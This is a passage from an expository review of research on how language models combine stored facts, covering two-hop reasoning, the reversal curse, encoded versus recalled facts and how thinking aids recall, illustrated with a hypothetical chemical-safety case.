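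They also added a training signal that rewarded Llama for representing the bridge entity internally just after the words that described it. This signal did not help either, and the model learned to represent the entity only for the questions it trained on, not for new ones. They point out that the signal rewarded the model for forming the bridge entity but did not train it to use that entity to look up the next fact.

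### Where the combination succeeds

The same researchers found three situations in which models did answer two-hop questions immediately. In one, both facts about a couple appeared in the same training document, and Llama scored above chance on the unseen questions. This may not involve any chaining, because when "Russ" and "Showing" occur in one text, the model can learn to predict the second directly from the first, without going through Hay.

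The benefit also depended on what came between the two facts. Extra sentences about the same couple reduced it only slightly. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten others lowered it to chance, although the model still gave the right city a somewhat higher probability than a random one.

Llama also had some success when the facts were in the prompt. The researchers gave it, without any fine-tuning, the facts for eleven triplets in random order and asked about one of them, and its accuracy was above zero. But models can still fail when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested language models trained from scratch on about the simplest two-hop question possible. The prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that one person's birth year was the same as another's, then asked for a birth year that the model could find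 only by following one of these links. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent, and no model reliably beat that, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training. The best models, ordinary transformers, reached about 50 per cent, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Some of the difficulty is therefore in combining the facts, and not only in retrieving them from the weights.

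In the last situation, the model had learned one of the facts in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 17 small sets of facts that linked fictional people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". Llama had already learned in pretraining who created Scala. The researchers then asked it questions such as who created Nadia's favourite language. Llama recalled over 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the old ones, and it answered roughly 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. No text could have linked an invented person to Scala's creator, so the model must have combined the two facts. But a model that combined every pair it could recall would have scored about 65 per cent.

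They found this result surprising. A chain with one fine-tuned fact does not fail, which suggests that models do not store fine-tuned facts in some inferior way that prevents their use in reasoning.

Balesni and colleagues warn that researchers can be misled by spurious successes, where a model has memorised the answer or found a shortcut, and by spurious failures, which come from an artificial experiment and not from any limit of the model. The Scala experiment shows that language models can combine stored facts without writing them down, though someone who saw only the results on invented triplets might conclude that they cannot. Balesni and colleagues say their own design may have caused a spurious failure, because each bridge entity appeared in two single facts and at most one two-hop question, and earlier work on small models suggests that models learn to chain facts only when combinations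 greatly outnumber single facts.

These results suggest that if the Corlite model learned the two facts from separate documents in fine-tuning, its immediate answer will ignore the danger. If it had instead learned how Corlite behaves with water in pretraining, it might sometimes choose foam.

### Real facts and newer models

To see how models handle facts from pretraining, Balesni and colleagues also tested 19 commercial and open models on questions such as "Who is the founder of the record label of The Centurians?" They counted a question only if the model could answer both of the single-fact questions it combines. They also excluded any question the model could still answer with part of it missing, since that suggests a shortcut. All the models did much better with thinking than without, though the gap seemed to be smaller for larger models. Without thinking, many models scored zero on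 most categories of question. The test did not include models designed for reasoning, because their thinking cannot always be switched off.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, later tested more recent models on real facts and reported the results in blog posts. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Models had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, correctly answered 60 per cent of the questions that required combining two facts and 34 per cent of those that required combining three. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7 and 3.9 per cent.

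Gemini got its scores with the help of filler tokens, which are irrelevant tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. They contain no reasoning steps, but processing them lets the model do more computation before it answers. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 per cent on two-hop questions and 18 per cent on three-hop questions. The model had the same facts and the same questions in both conditions, so without the filler tokens it failed to combine some facts that it was able to combine.

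Greenblatt built his questions to make memorised answers and lucky guesses unlikely, but he acknowledges that they cover a fairly narrow range of facts. His scores are also not comparable with those of Balesni and colleagues on invented triplets, because Gemini learned its facts in pretraining, from a vast body of text in which many of the entities appear in all sorts of combinations. Nobody has shown that Gemini would do as well with two facts learned from two isolated documents, as in the Corlite case.

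### Why the second step fails

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause inside a small model that they could train and inspect completely. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 symbolic facts, each linking one of 2,000 entities to another through a relation, and on 273,600 two-hop examples. They left 5 per cent of the single facts out of the two-hop examples, so the model learned each of these facts on its own and never saw it in a combination.

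They then asked new two-hop questions, which differed in whether the first or second fact had been set aside. The table compares the ordinary model with a looped version, explained below.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in combinations | Seen in combinations | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Set aside | Seen in combinations | Improved late in training | 97% |
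| Seen in combinations | Set aside | Near chance | 97% |
| Set aside | Set aside | Near chance | 84% |

The model could use a set-aside fact to get to the bridge entity, but not to get from the bridge entity to the answer. This may explain the Scala result, in which the invented fact came first and the pretraining fact second. Pretraining text had presumably already used facts about Scala in many combinations.

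Zhang and colleagues tracked the model's progress through its layers with the logit lens, which converts the model's internal activity after a given layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. By layer 5, the bridge entity had a high probability at the position of the first relation. After that layer, the probability of the final answer began to rise at the position of the second relation. The model therefore does the first step in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers.

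The researchers tested whether the model represented the bridge entity in a general way. Many facts lead to the same entity, so they took its layer-5 representation from one fact and put it into a two-hop question that reached the entity through another. Late in training the model still answered correctly, even when the transplanted representation came from a fact that had been set aside. The lower layers were therefore representing the entity in a form the upper layers could use, even for those facts.

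The model failed to combine the facts because of how training had prepared its upper layers. When the model trains on a single fact, such as "Corlite reacts violently with water", the lower layers have already found the answer by the time the upper layers run, so the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. The upper layers learn to look up a fact about an entity only from the two-hop training examples, and only for the second facts in those examples. In a new two-hop question, the lower layers first have to find "Corlite". Once they have found it, the forward pass is already past the layers that could look up what Corlite does.

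Two further experiments support this account. In the first, a linear formula predicted the model's final state from its state at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less accurately for two-hop questions. This suggests that on two-hop questions the upper layers do more than convert a finished answer into an output. In the second, the researchers gave the upper layers extra training on the set-aside facts, presented as internal representations instead of tokens. This training included no two-hop examples, but it greatly improved performance on the questions the model had failed. The model already had the facts but could not use them in its upper layers.

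The looped model does not need that extra training. It runs the same four layers twice and feeds the output of the first pass into the second. The second pass can look up any fact that the first can, provided that the bridge entity arrives in a form the layers can use. Because the layers are shared, training pushes the model to represent an entity it has worked out in the same way as an entity in its input. The similarity between these representations was 0.81 in the looped model and −0.003 in the ordinary one, on a scale where 1 means that two patterns point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The looped model also worked on sentences from a real collection of facts, though less well, scoring between 62 and 79 per cent on questions whose second fact it had never seen in a combination.

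Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a loop does not always enable a model to combine facts. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues had used about seven two-hop examples for each single fact that could appear in them. With only two or four per fact, a looped model correctly answered at most 1.2 per cent of questions whose bridge entity had never been a bridge in training. Zhang and Chen then built Baton, a family of looped models that convert the bridge entity back into a token embedding before the second pass, the same form the model would receive if a user had typed the name.

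Their best-performing design answered 99 per cent of these questions when they trained it only to predict answers. When they changed only the input to the second pass, giving it the raw internal state instead of the embedding, accuracy fell to 2 per cent, although the model still identified the right bridge entity in at least 99.9 per cent of the questions. Balesni and colleagues had suspected a problem of this kind, hypothesising that training teaches a model to represent an entity as something to output, and that this representation does not work as the starting point for another lookup.

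Language models, however, train on every token, not only on answers. When Zhang and Chen trained the same design in the usual way, its accuracy on these questions peaked at 78 per cent on average but ended at 49 per cent. The model still recalled each individual fact and nearly always found the right bridge entity. Supplying the correct bridge entity by hand raised the final score by at most 18 percentage points. The loss was in the second step, and they do not know what caused it. It went away when they trained on only the answer in each two-hop sentence, in a version of training that already used smoothed targets.

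These are small models trained on artificial sentences, and how much carries over to a large commercial model is uncertain. If the same mechanism operates in version two of the Corlite case, the model represents "Corlite" at some layer while it answers "water", whereas the model in version one probably does not.

### Patterns spread over many documents

In the experiments described so far, each fact needed for the conclusion was written out in some training document. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer something that no document contained. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on five tasks and GPT-4 on four of them. They then asked the models directly about the hidden information, with no examples in the prompt and no reasoning before the answer.

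| Task | Training text | Hidden information | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances between "City 50337" and known cities | Which city it is | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name | What the function does | Defined most of the simple functions |
| Coins | Single tosses of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but better than baseline |
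| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from either of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | The value of each one | Gave the right value 80% probability on average |

The training text for the Locations task never named the five hidden cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos). The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances, so that the model could not match them to memorised figures. The fine-tuned models could also use what they had inferred. When they had to choose the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one 57 per cent probability. This requires inferring the place from the distances and then the food from the place.

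The Coins task shows how much data a model can pool. It takes at least 122 tosses to distinguish, with 90 per cent confidence, a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. The models seldom gave the right figure outright. But by comparing how much probability the models gave to 80 per cent, the researchers could identify which coin 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4 had trained on.

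Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. GPT-3.5 did worse on every task and essentially failed on three. Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite for reversal, where models used facts in the prompt far more easily than facts from fine-tuning. Treutlein's comparison is not quite fair to prompting, because fine-tuning used thousands of documents and the researchers chose the tasks to demonstrate what fine-tuning could do. Still, it suggests that the fine-tuned model does not answer by recalling its training examples and reasoning from them, since it should then also have managed with the examples in the prompt. More likely, the inference took place during training, and the weights now hold the conclusion itself.

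In the Functions task, the training text always gave an input and asked for the output, but the fine-tuned models could also work backwards from an output to its input, which seems to avoid the reversal curse. The researchers suggest that the models could do this because the functions were simple rules, such as adding 14, and the models had already learned to invert such rules in pretraining. A model can't work out a composer's name this way, because no rule produces the name from the title of the work.

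The models often failed when they had to combine two things they had inferred. When asked to apply one hidden function after another, they beat the baseline by only 6 per cent, even though their training had included practice at composing other functions. They beat it by 20 per cent when adding or subtracting two functions. They struggled to define functions that both multiplied and added, and in the Locations task they predicted distances poorly for cities near the hidden one. Performance also varied with the wording of the question. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task that both models did, but the researchers thought it unlikely that models of the time would make such inferences in situations that matter for safety, which would need much more complex reasoning.

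Later work has looked at other conclusions that a model might draw from its training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which models could describe the behaviour shown in their training examples, although the examples never described it. The paper also covers abduction, in which a model uses facts it learned earlier to infer a hypothesis that would explain its observations. Such reasoning may explain an earlier finding that models absorb more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, since the model would have implicitly inferred which sources agree with its other training data.

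### Associations without good reason

Models may sometimes succeed at out-of-context reasoning without doing much reasoning. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the same mechanism leads models to draw correct conclusions from new facts and to make up false ones. If a model learns that several people live in Paris and speak French, and that Raul also lives in Paris, it may conclude that Raul speaks French. If the training text had instead paired living in Paris with writing code in Java, the model might conclude just as readily that Raul codes in Java.

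To test this, they fine-tuned five models on invented people. The training text gave one fact about everybody, such as the person's city, and a second fact, such as the person's language, for only 20 per cent of them. They then asked the models for the missing second facts. One dataset used real pairs of city and language, another matched each city with a wrong language, and three used arbitrary pairs, such as professions and colours. The table gives the average rank of the answer that fitted the pattern, out of ten candidates, where 0 means the model rated it most likely.

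| Model | City and language, real | City and language, mismatched | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

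A model that ordered the ten candidates at random would average 4.5, and one that had learned only which five suited the question would average 2 by ordering those five at random. Most scores for made-up pairs are well below 2, so the models had usually learned the association itself. A few are too close to 2 to be informative, and Qwen-2 failed on two of the datasets. The real pairs had the best scores, probably because pretraining had already linked those cities and languages.

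A one-layer model shows why such associations form so easily. As in the theory of the reversal curse, training favours a matrix with a small nuclear norm. Suppose the training text gives Alice's city and language but only the city for Raul. Take a small matrix whose columns stand for Alice and Raul and whose rows stand for "Paris" and "French". The top row is (1, 1), because both live in Paris. The bottom row is (1, *x*), where *x* is the strength of the link from Raul to French. As with the identity bridge, raising *x* from 0 to 1 lowers the norm from √5 to 2, so training links Raul to French by making his column match Alice's.

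Huang and colleagues prove a more general result. For trained facts, the right answer must score at least 1 higher than every wrong one. For the missing second facts, its lead is at least the square root of the number of people with both facts divided by the number with only one, capped at 1. When 20 per cent of people have both facts, this minimum is √(20/80), or 0.5. The lead is positive as long as anyone has both facts, and the formula does not depend on whether the two facts are really connected.

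The result depends on Huang and colleagues' model keeping two matrices and multiplying them together, as real transformers do. If the model had stored only their product, training would have favoured a small Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the Raul example, this norm is √3 when *x* is 0 and 2 when *x* is 1, so *x* would have stayed at 0 and the link would not have formed. In the researchers' experiments, both designs fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with two matrices gave the right answers for the missing facts.

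"Hallucination" is a debatable name for what the model did with the made-up pairs. Everyone in the training text whose city and language were both given fitted the pattern, and the researchers scored answers that followed it as correct. A statistician with no other information might have made the same guess. But the model would form the same link if the pattern were a coincidence, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it has judged how well the facts support that answer. The one-layer model also reaches the answer without looking up one fact and then another, which the models of Balesni and colleagues could not do.

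### Types of failure

The failures differ in how the missing answer relates to what the model has learned. The last row describes the opposite error, in which the model draws a conclusion its facts do not justify. Version one of the Corlite case involves the first two types, and version two involves only the second.

| Failure | What the model has learned | What is missing | Logical relation |
|---|---|---|---|
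| Reversal | "A is B", where B fits only A | A, when the question gives B | Equivalent: it is the same fact in the other order |
| Uncombined facts | "A's spouse is B" and "B comes from C" | Where A's spouse comes from | Follows from the two facts together, but from neither alone |
| Missed pattern | Many separate observations, such as tosses of one coin | The rule or hidden value behind them | The observations make it probable but do not entail it |
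| Uncombined patterns | Two rules, each inferred from examples | The result of applying one rule after the other | Follows from the two rules, which are themselves only probable |
| Unjustified association | Several people with both of two unrelated traits, and one person with the first | A reason to expect the second trait in that person | Does not follow, and has only weak support if the pairing is a coincidence |

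## Whether an unreached fact is stored, and what recovers it

A model that cannot answer a reverse question may never have stored the fact. It may instead have stored the fact in a form that could answer the question but fail to recall it, or have stored it only from A to B. The experiments on invented facts rule out that the models never stored the facts, because the models answered forward questions about them. Failed recall and one-way storage are harder to tell apart, since both produce the same wrong answer.

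In version one of the Corlite case, this difference affects how the model could recover the name. If the model has a link from the drums to "Corlite" but cannot use it, a better cue might be enough. If it has no such link, it can reach the name only by an indirect route.

### Encoding and knowing

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish facts that a model lacks (the empty shelves) from facts that it has but cannot get at (the lost keys). They took 2,150 facts, each linking two entities, from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. A direct question asks for the entity that comes later in the paragraph, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one. For example, one paragraph is about Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The direct question asks who the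 bassist was, and the reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with those three.

The researchers tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without thinking. Each model answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

They say that a model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of two tests that recreate the original context, because a model that can reproduce a fact anywhere must have stored it. In one test, the model continues the Wikipedia paragraph from just before the later entity. In the other, it reads the same text and then answers a direct question. Thinking is off in both so that the model cannot work the answer out. A model knows a fact if it correctly answers all four questions asked without the paragraph, two direct and two reverse, in different wordings.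 All four are required because a model that can use a fact should not depend on the wording or direction of the question.

These definitions give five profiles. The table shows how the facts divided among them for four of the models.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
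| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without thinking, they still failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent of them according to the paper's introduction, or 26 to 34 per cent according to its results. Between the Gemma models with 1 billion and 27 billion weights, encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 per cent, but recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent. The larger model had stored many more facts, including many that it could not produce when asked an ordinary question.

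Recall also depended on how well known a fact was. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones without thinking, but only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones.

The direction of a question also affected recall. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74 per cent. Every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash did worse on the reverse questions. Rewording a question without changing its direction had no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons. For 40 to 50 per cent of the facts that the larger models did not know, they failed only the reverse questions.

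The reverse disadvantage disappeared when Calderon and colleagues turned the questions into multiple choice with four options. Reverse questions were then easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. The researchers argue that a model with no knowledge of the reverse direction should struggle in both formats. They conclude that the reversal curse is "a recall phenomenon rather than a lack of bidirectional association".

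### What a right choice shows

This conclusion does not follow, because a multiple-choice question puts the answer in the prompt. Suppose a model has stored the fact about Love and Money only in the direction from the band to the bassist. If asked which band Bobby Paterson formed, it cannot retrieve the band from his name. But if "Love and Money" is one of the options, the model can recall Paterson from what it learned about the band and match him to the name in the question, using the fact only in the direction it was learned. We would therefore expect good recognition from one-way storage as well as from failed recall.

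The definition of encoding has a similar limitation, because both encoding tests follow the order of the Wikipedia paragraph and so show only that the model can get from the earlier entity to the later one. If the model then fails the reverse questions even with thinking, Calderon and colleagues count this as a recall failure, whether or not the weights contain any link in the other direction. They did consider that restricting the comparison to encoded facts might favour the direct questions, since these have the same answers as the encoding tests. The gap between direct and reverse questions remained when they dropped the restriction, and also when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. These checks show that the gap is real, but they don't identify its cause.

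Invented facts give a cleaner test, because researchers know which order the model has seen. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models of 7 to 13 billion weights on facts about celebrities invented by Berglund and colleagues, giving each fact in only one order. They then asked open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent. They scored open answers by how many of the right answer's words they contained. The table gives the range across the six models.

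| Order in the training text | Question gives | Answer is | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Name | Description | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name, then description | Description | Name | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description, then name | Description | Name | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description, then name | Name | Description | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

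The second row has the same pattern as the Wikipedia results. The models could hardly ever produce the name from the description, but they usually picked it out of four. Here, they could not have learned the reverse direction from other texts, because the people do not exist. Berglund and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on such facts left the right name no more likely than a random one, so models can apparently recognize the right name without a measurable reverse link. This inference combines results from different models and training methods, and Lin and colleagues did not repeat the probability comparison.

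A further experiment examined how four of the models reached their choices by having them write down the most relevant fact they knew before choosing an option. When the question gave a description and the options were names, 82 to 97 per cent of the facts they wrote about the people in the second row had a name as the subject. The models started from the options and recalled what they had learned about each name, as a forward check requires.

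Lin and colleagues use the third row of the table to argue that the models were not choosing an option merely because it had appeared near the question's words in training. That shortcut should have worked equally well for facts with the description first, since the same words appear together in either order. But on those facts the models did little better than guessing.

The third row is also strange because the models failed in the direction they had learned. They could name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" when asked an open question, but they could not pick him out when the same question came with four names. Llama-2-13B wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the work, and chose him instead of the correct answer, Uriah Hawthorne. Lin and colleagues suggest that models tend strongly to start from names when recalling facts about people. After training with the description first, the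 models cannot get from a name to the description, and they do not start from the description, which would have led them to the answer.

Measurements inside two Llama-2 models fit this account, since names contributed more to the answer than descriptions did in the middle and later layers. The tendency was hard to remove. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed near chance when the researchers trained for 20 passes through the data instead of three. Practice on multiple-choice questions about another group of invented people helped with that group but not with the original one. Llama-3 with 70 billion weights behaved the same way. Lin and colleagues do not know where the tendency comes from, though they mention that names may be more common as the subjects of sentences in pretraining text.

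A multiple-choice test can make a one-way fact look like a two-way one, because the model checks the options forwards. It can also make a model appear to lack a fact that it would have produced without the options, so recognition is not just an easier version of recall. In these experiments, the forward check worked when the learned order started from the name, but the models did not use it when they would have had to start from a description.

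### Facts that models may have met in both orders

GPT-5 answered 74 per cent of the reverse questions about Wikipedia facts without thinking, whereas models usually score close to zero in reverse on invented facts. GPT-5 is a much larger model, but a simpler explanation is that it may also have read about the Wikipedia facts elsewhere, in the opposite order. Another page might begin with Bobby Paterson and then mention his band, and a model trained on both texts could have learned each direction separately. Calderon and colleagues did not examine the training data, which the companies do not publish, so their labels "direct" and "reverse" describe the order in the Wikipedia paragraph, which may not be the only order in the training data.

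This explanation would also fit the results on rare facts. A popular fact appears in many texts, so it is more likely to appear in both orders. A rare fact might appear only on its Wikipedia page and in copies of it, always with the same entity first. The model would then encode the fact, since encoding needs only one order, but fail the reverse questions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because models also fail to recall some encoded facts when asked direct questions.

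Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li tested the idea of a pure recall failure in 2023, in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*. If a model has stored the reverse direction and only lacks the skill of recalling it, practice on other facts should teach it that skill. They trained on their invented biographies, which always put the person's name first, and added reverse questions with answers for half of the people. They then asked the same kinds of question about the other half.

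This kind of practice works for forward questions. When the biographies came in varied wordings and sentence orders, models that had practised on half of the people correctly answered more than 96 per cent of the forward questions about the rest. Accuracy on reverse questions stayed close to zero, even when the question gave all six details from a biography and asked only for the first name. Using 50 times as many people and models more than five times as large made no difference. Reverse accuracy improved only when the researchers changed the biographies so that some details came before the name.

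*Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* found a similar pattern with facts from Wikidata, a large public database.

In that 2024 study, the inverses of the test facts were deliberately left out of the training set. As training went on, the models reproduced more of the facts in the original order, but their answers to the inverse questions barely improved. The models had clearly stored the facts they reproduced, so missing storage cannot explain the failure on the inverse questions.

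These results make one-way storage the better explanation wherever a model was trained on a fact in only one order. Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that even repaired models seem to store the two directions as separate entries also supports this. The failures on the Wikipedia facts probably have mixed causes. Some facts may never have appeared in reverse order in the training data, and others may have appeared that way too rarely for the model to recall them reliably.

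To separate these cases, one could take the reverse questions that a model fails and compare the probability of the right answer with that of similar wrong ones, as Berglund and colleagues did. If the right answer were clearly more likely, the model would have some link in that direction. But Calderon and colleagues could not see token probabilities for most of the commercial models, so they relied on repeated answers instead.

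### How thinking could recover a reversed fact

Thinking helped the models recover many of the facts that they could not recall directly. For 33.7 per cent of all the facts, GPT-5 had encoded the fact but could not recall it without thinking. When it could think, it recovered about 64 per cent of these, or 21.5 per cent of all the facts. The models trained to think before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of such facts, but at most 20 per cent of the facts that they had not encoded.

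On the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. The gap did not narrow in this way for the Gemma models, which have no special training in thinking and were only prompted to reason step by step.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model trained to think find a fact it has already stored, since each question needs only one fact. They rejected the explanation that thinking merely makes these models' answers more varied, so that a right one turns up more often by luck, because the models also gave the right answer more consistently across the eight attempts. In the three larger Gemma models, step-by-step prompting made an occasional right answer more likely but consistent success less likely, as expected if the gain came from luck.

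But a model could also recover a reversed fact without recalling it backwards, by thinking of candidates and checking each one forwards. Asked to name the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, a model that can think might list famous actors, recall each one's mother, and stop when it reaches Pfeiffer. Each recall would go from child to mother, the order in which the model learned the fact, so its weights would need no link from Pfeiffer to Cruise.

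This explanation predicts that thinking will help more with reverse questions than with direct ones, and mostly with encoded facts, because the check needs the fact in its original order. Calderon and colleagues found both patterns. Their recovery rates therefore do not show that the models had a reverse link before they started thinking.

The hard step is thinking of the right name. Suppose a model lists the right name 30 per cent of the time, and the forward check confirms that name 90 per cent of the time when it is listed. If the model never accepts a wrong name first, it will recover 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 per cent, of the facts. A longer list makes the right name more likely to appear, but it also gives the model more chances to accept a wrong one.

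Film stars are easy to list because many texts list them. Corlite is harder to list if every training sentence about it begins with its name, because going from "industrial powders" to "Corlite" is then also a reverse question. The model might still produce the name at the start of a sentence, as the training text did, but there are an enormous number of other ways to start a sentence.

There is some evidence that models do things of this kind. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps with simple factual questions, using three models that can run with thinking on or off. When thinking, the models seldom worked through a problem in steps, and tended instead to list possible answers, recall related facts or describe a plan for a search. The researchers also drew up to 100 answers to each question, and thinking increased the number of questions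 that a model got right at least once, in one case nearly doubling it. Thinking therefore recovered more than the facts that a model would have found with a few more attempts.

Some of the benefit of thinking came from computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy was 26.2 per cent on one set of questions and 55.4 per cent on another, compared with 20.6 and 45.7 per cent with no thinking. Like Greenblatt's filler tokens, the repeated words contained no information about the answer.

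The content of the thinking helped as well. The researchers extracted the facts Gemini had written, deleted any statement that connected the answer to the question, and put the remaining facts in the prompt with thinking turned off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. Without thinking, for example, it misidentified the tenth king of Nepal, but it named the right person when the prompt contained the facts it had recalled about the other kings.

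The deleted statements would have included any written forward check, so forward checks cannot account for all of this gain. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that related facts help the model reach the answer. But they left the answer in where the thinking mentioned it without connecting it to the question, so the model may sometimes have recognised the answer in the prompt.

A model can also answer a reverse question indirectly if the training text contains a suitable index. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9 per cent of the time but the previous sentence only 0.8 per cent. With the Bible, it could find the previous verse by writing down the number of the verse it had, such as 9:5, subtracting one, and recalling verse 9:4. This worked because Bible texts online have verse numbers both before and after the verses, so GPT-4 could get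 from a verse to its number, and from the previous number to the previous verse, by recalling text in its original order.

Thinking can also cause a model to answer wrongly, because it may recall something false. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts that Gemini wrote while thinking. On one set of questions, 41.4 per cent of the final answers were right when all the facts were correct, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. The difference probably arises partly because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

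*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, on two sets of factual questions. It found that the models did not do their best reasoning by default when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, can improve this reasoning. The paper notes that thinking that helps recall need not be a logical argument, since anything that brings the fact out will do.

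Neither Calderon and colleagues nor Gekhman and colleagues tested the forward check directly. A direct test would fine-tune a reasoning model on invented facts in one order, ask it reverse questions with thinking on, and see whether it finds the answer by listing names and checking them. It would also need to vary how easily the model can recall the right name, because the forward check should succeed only when the model can list that name.

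In version one of the Corlite case, the model learned the fact starting from the name, so it would probably recognise the powder if the user's message listed the powders at Site 7. With time to think but no list, it would have to recall the name "Corlite" on its own. If it wrongly wrote that the blue drums hold some harmless powder, thinking would have given it a reason to recommend water.

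## Information available for one purpose and not another

In version one of the Corlite case, the model can connect the powder to the blue drums when a question names Corlite, but not when it mentions only the drums, so it is hard to say whether the model knows what is in the drums. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) describe human memories that show the same pattern. They argue that an account of the information someone has must also include the conditions in which the person can use it.

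### The phone book, the neighbour and the word puzzle

Before people could look up telephone numbers online, computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which list entries by number instead of by name. A hacker who wanted to trick information out of whoever answered a certain number could look up the person's name and use it to gain their confidence. An ordinary phone book contained the same entries but was little help for this. The two books make the same information available for different purposes.

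Human memory often works like this too. In Elga and Rayo's main example, Jack seldom sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in flat 23-H. When asked who lives in 23-H, he says he knows but can't answer. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. He could put the right flat number on a letter to her, but he could not greet her by name through her door.

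Their other example is the puzzle of finding an English word that ends in "MT". Many people need a moment to think of "dreamt", although they have known the word and its spelling for years. If somebody had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "MT", they might have thought they already knew that. Elga and Rayo ask why the puzzle isn't trivial for people who already have the information that solves it. They answer that solving it makes old information accessible for a new purpose. Some philosophers would say that the solver also learns something new, but Elga and Rayo doubt this.

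Each example involves a single piece of information that is easy to retrieve in one direction and hard to retrieve in the other, as in the reversal curse. Unlike version two of the Corlite case, none of them requires a person to combine two separate facts.

### Access tables

By "accessible", Elga and Rayo mean immediately available. An elicitation condition is a choice situation for an agent, such as having to supply a name when given a flat number. An access table pairs each elicitation condition with the information that the agent can access in it. This is part of Jack's table:

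| Elicitation condition | Accessible information |
|---|---|
| Jack has to give the flat number for a name | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Jack has to give the name for a flat number | Nothing relevant |

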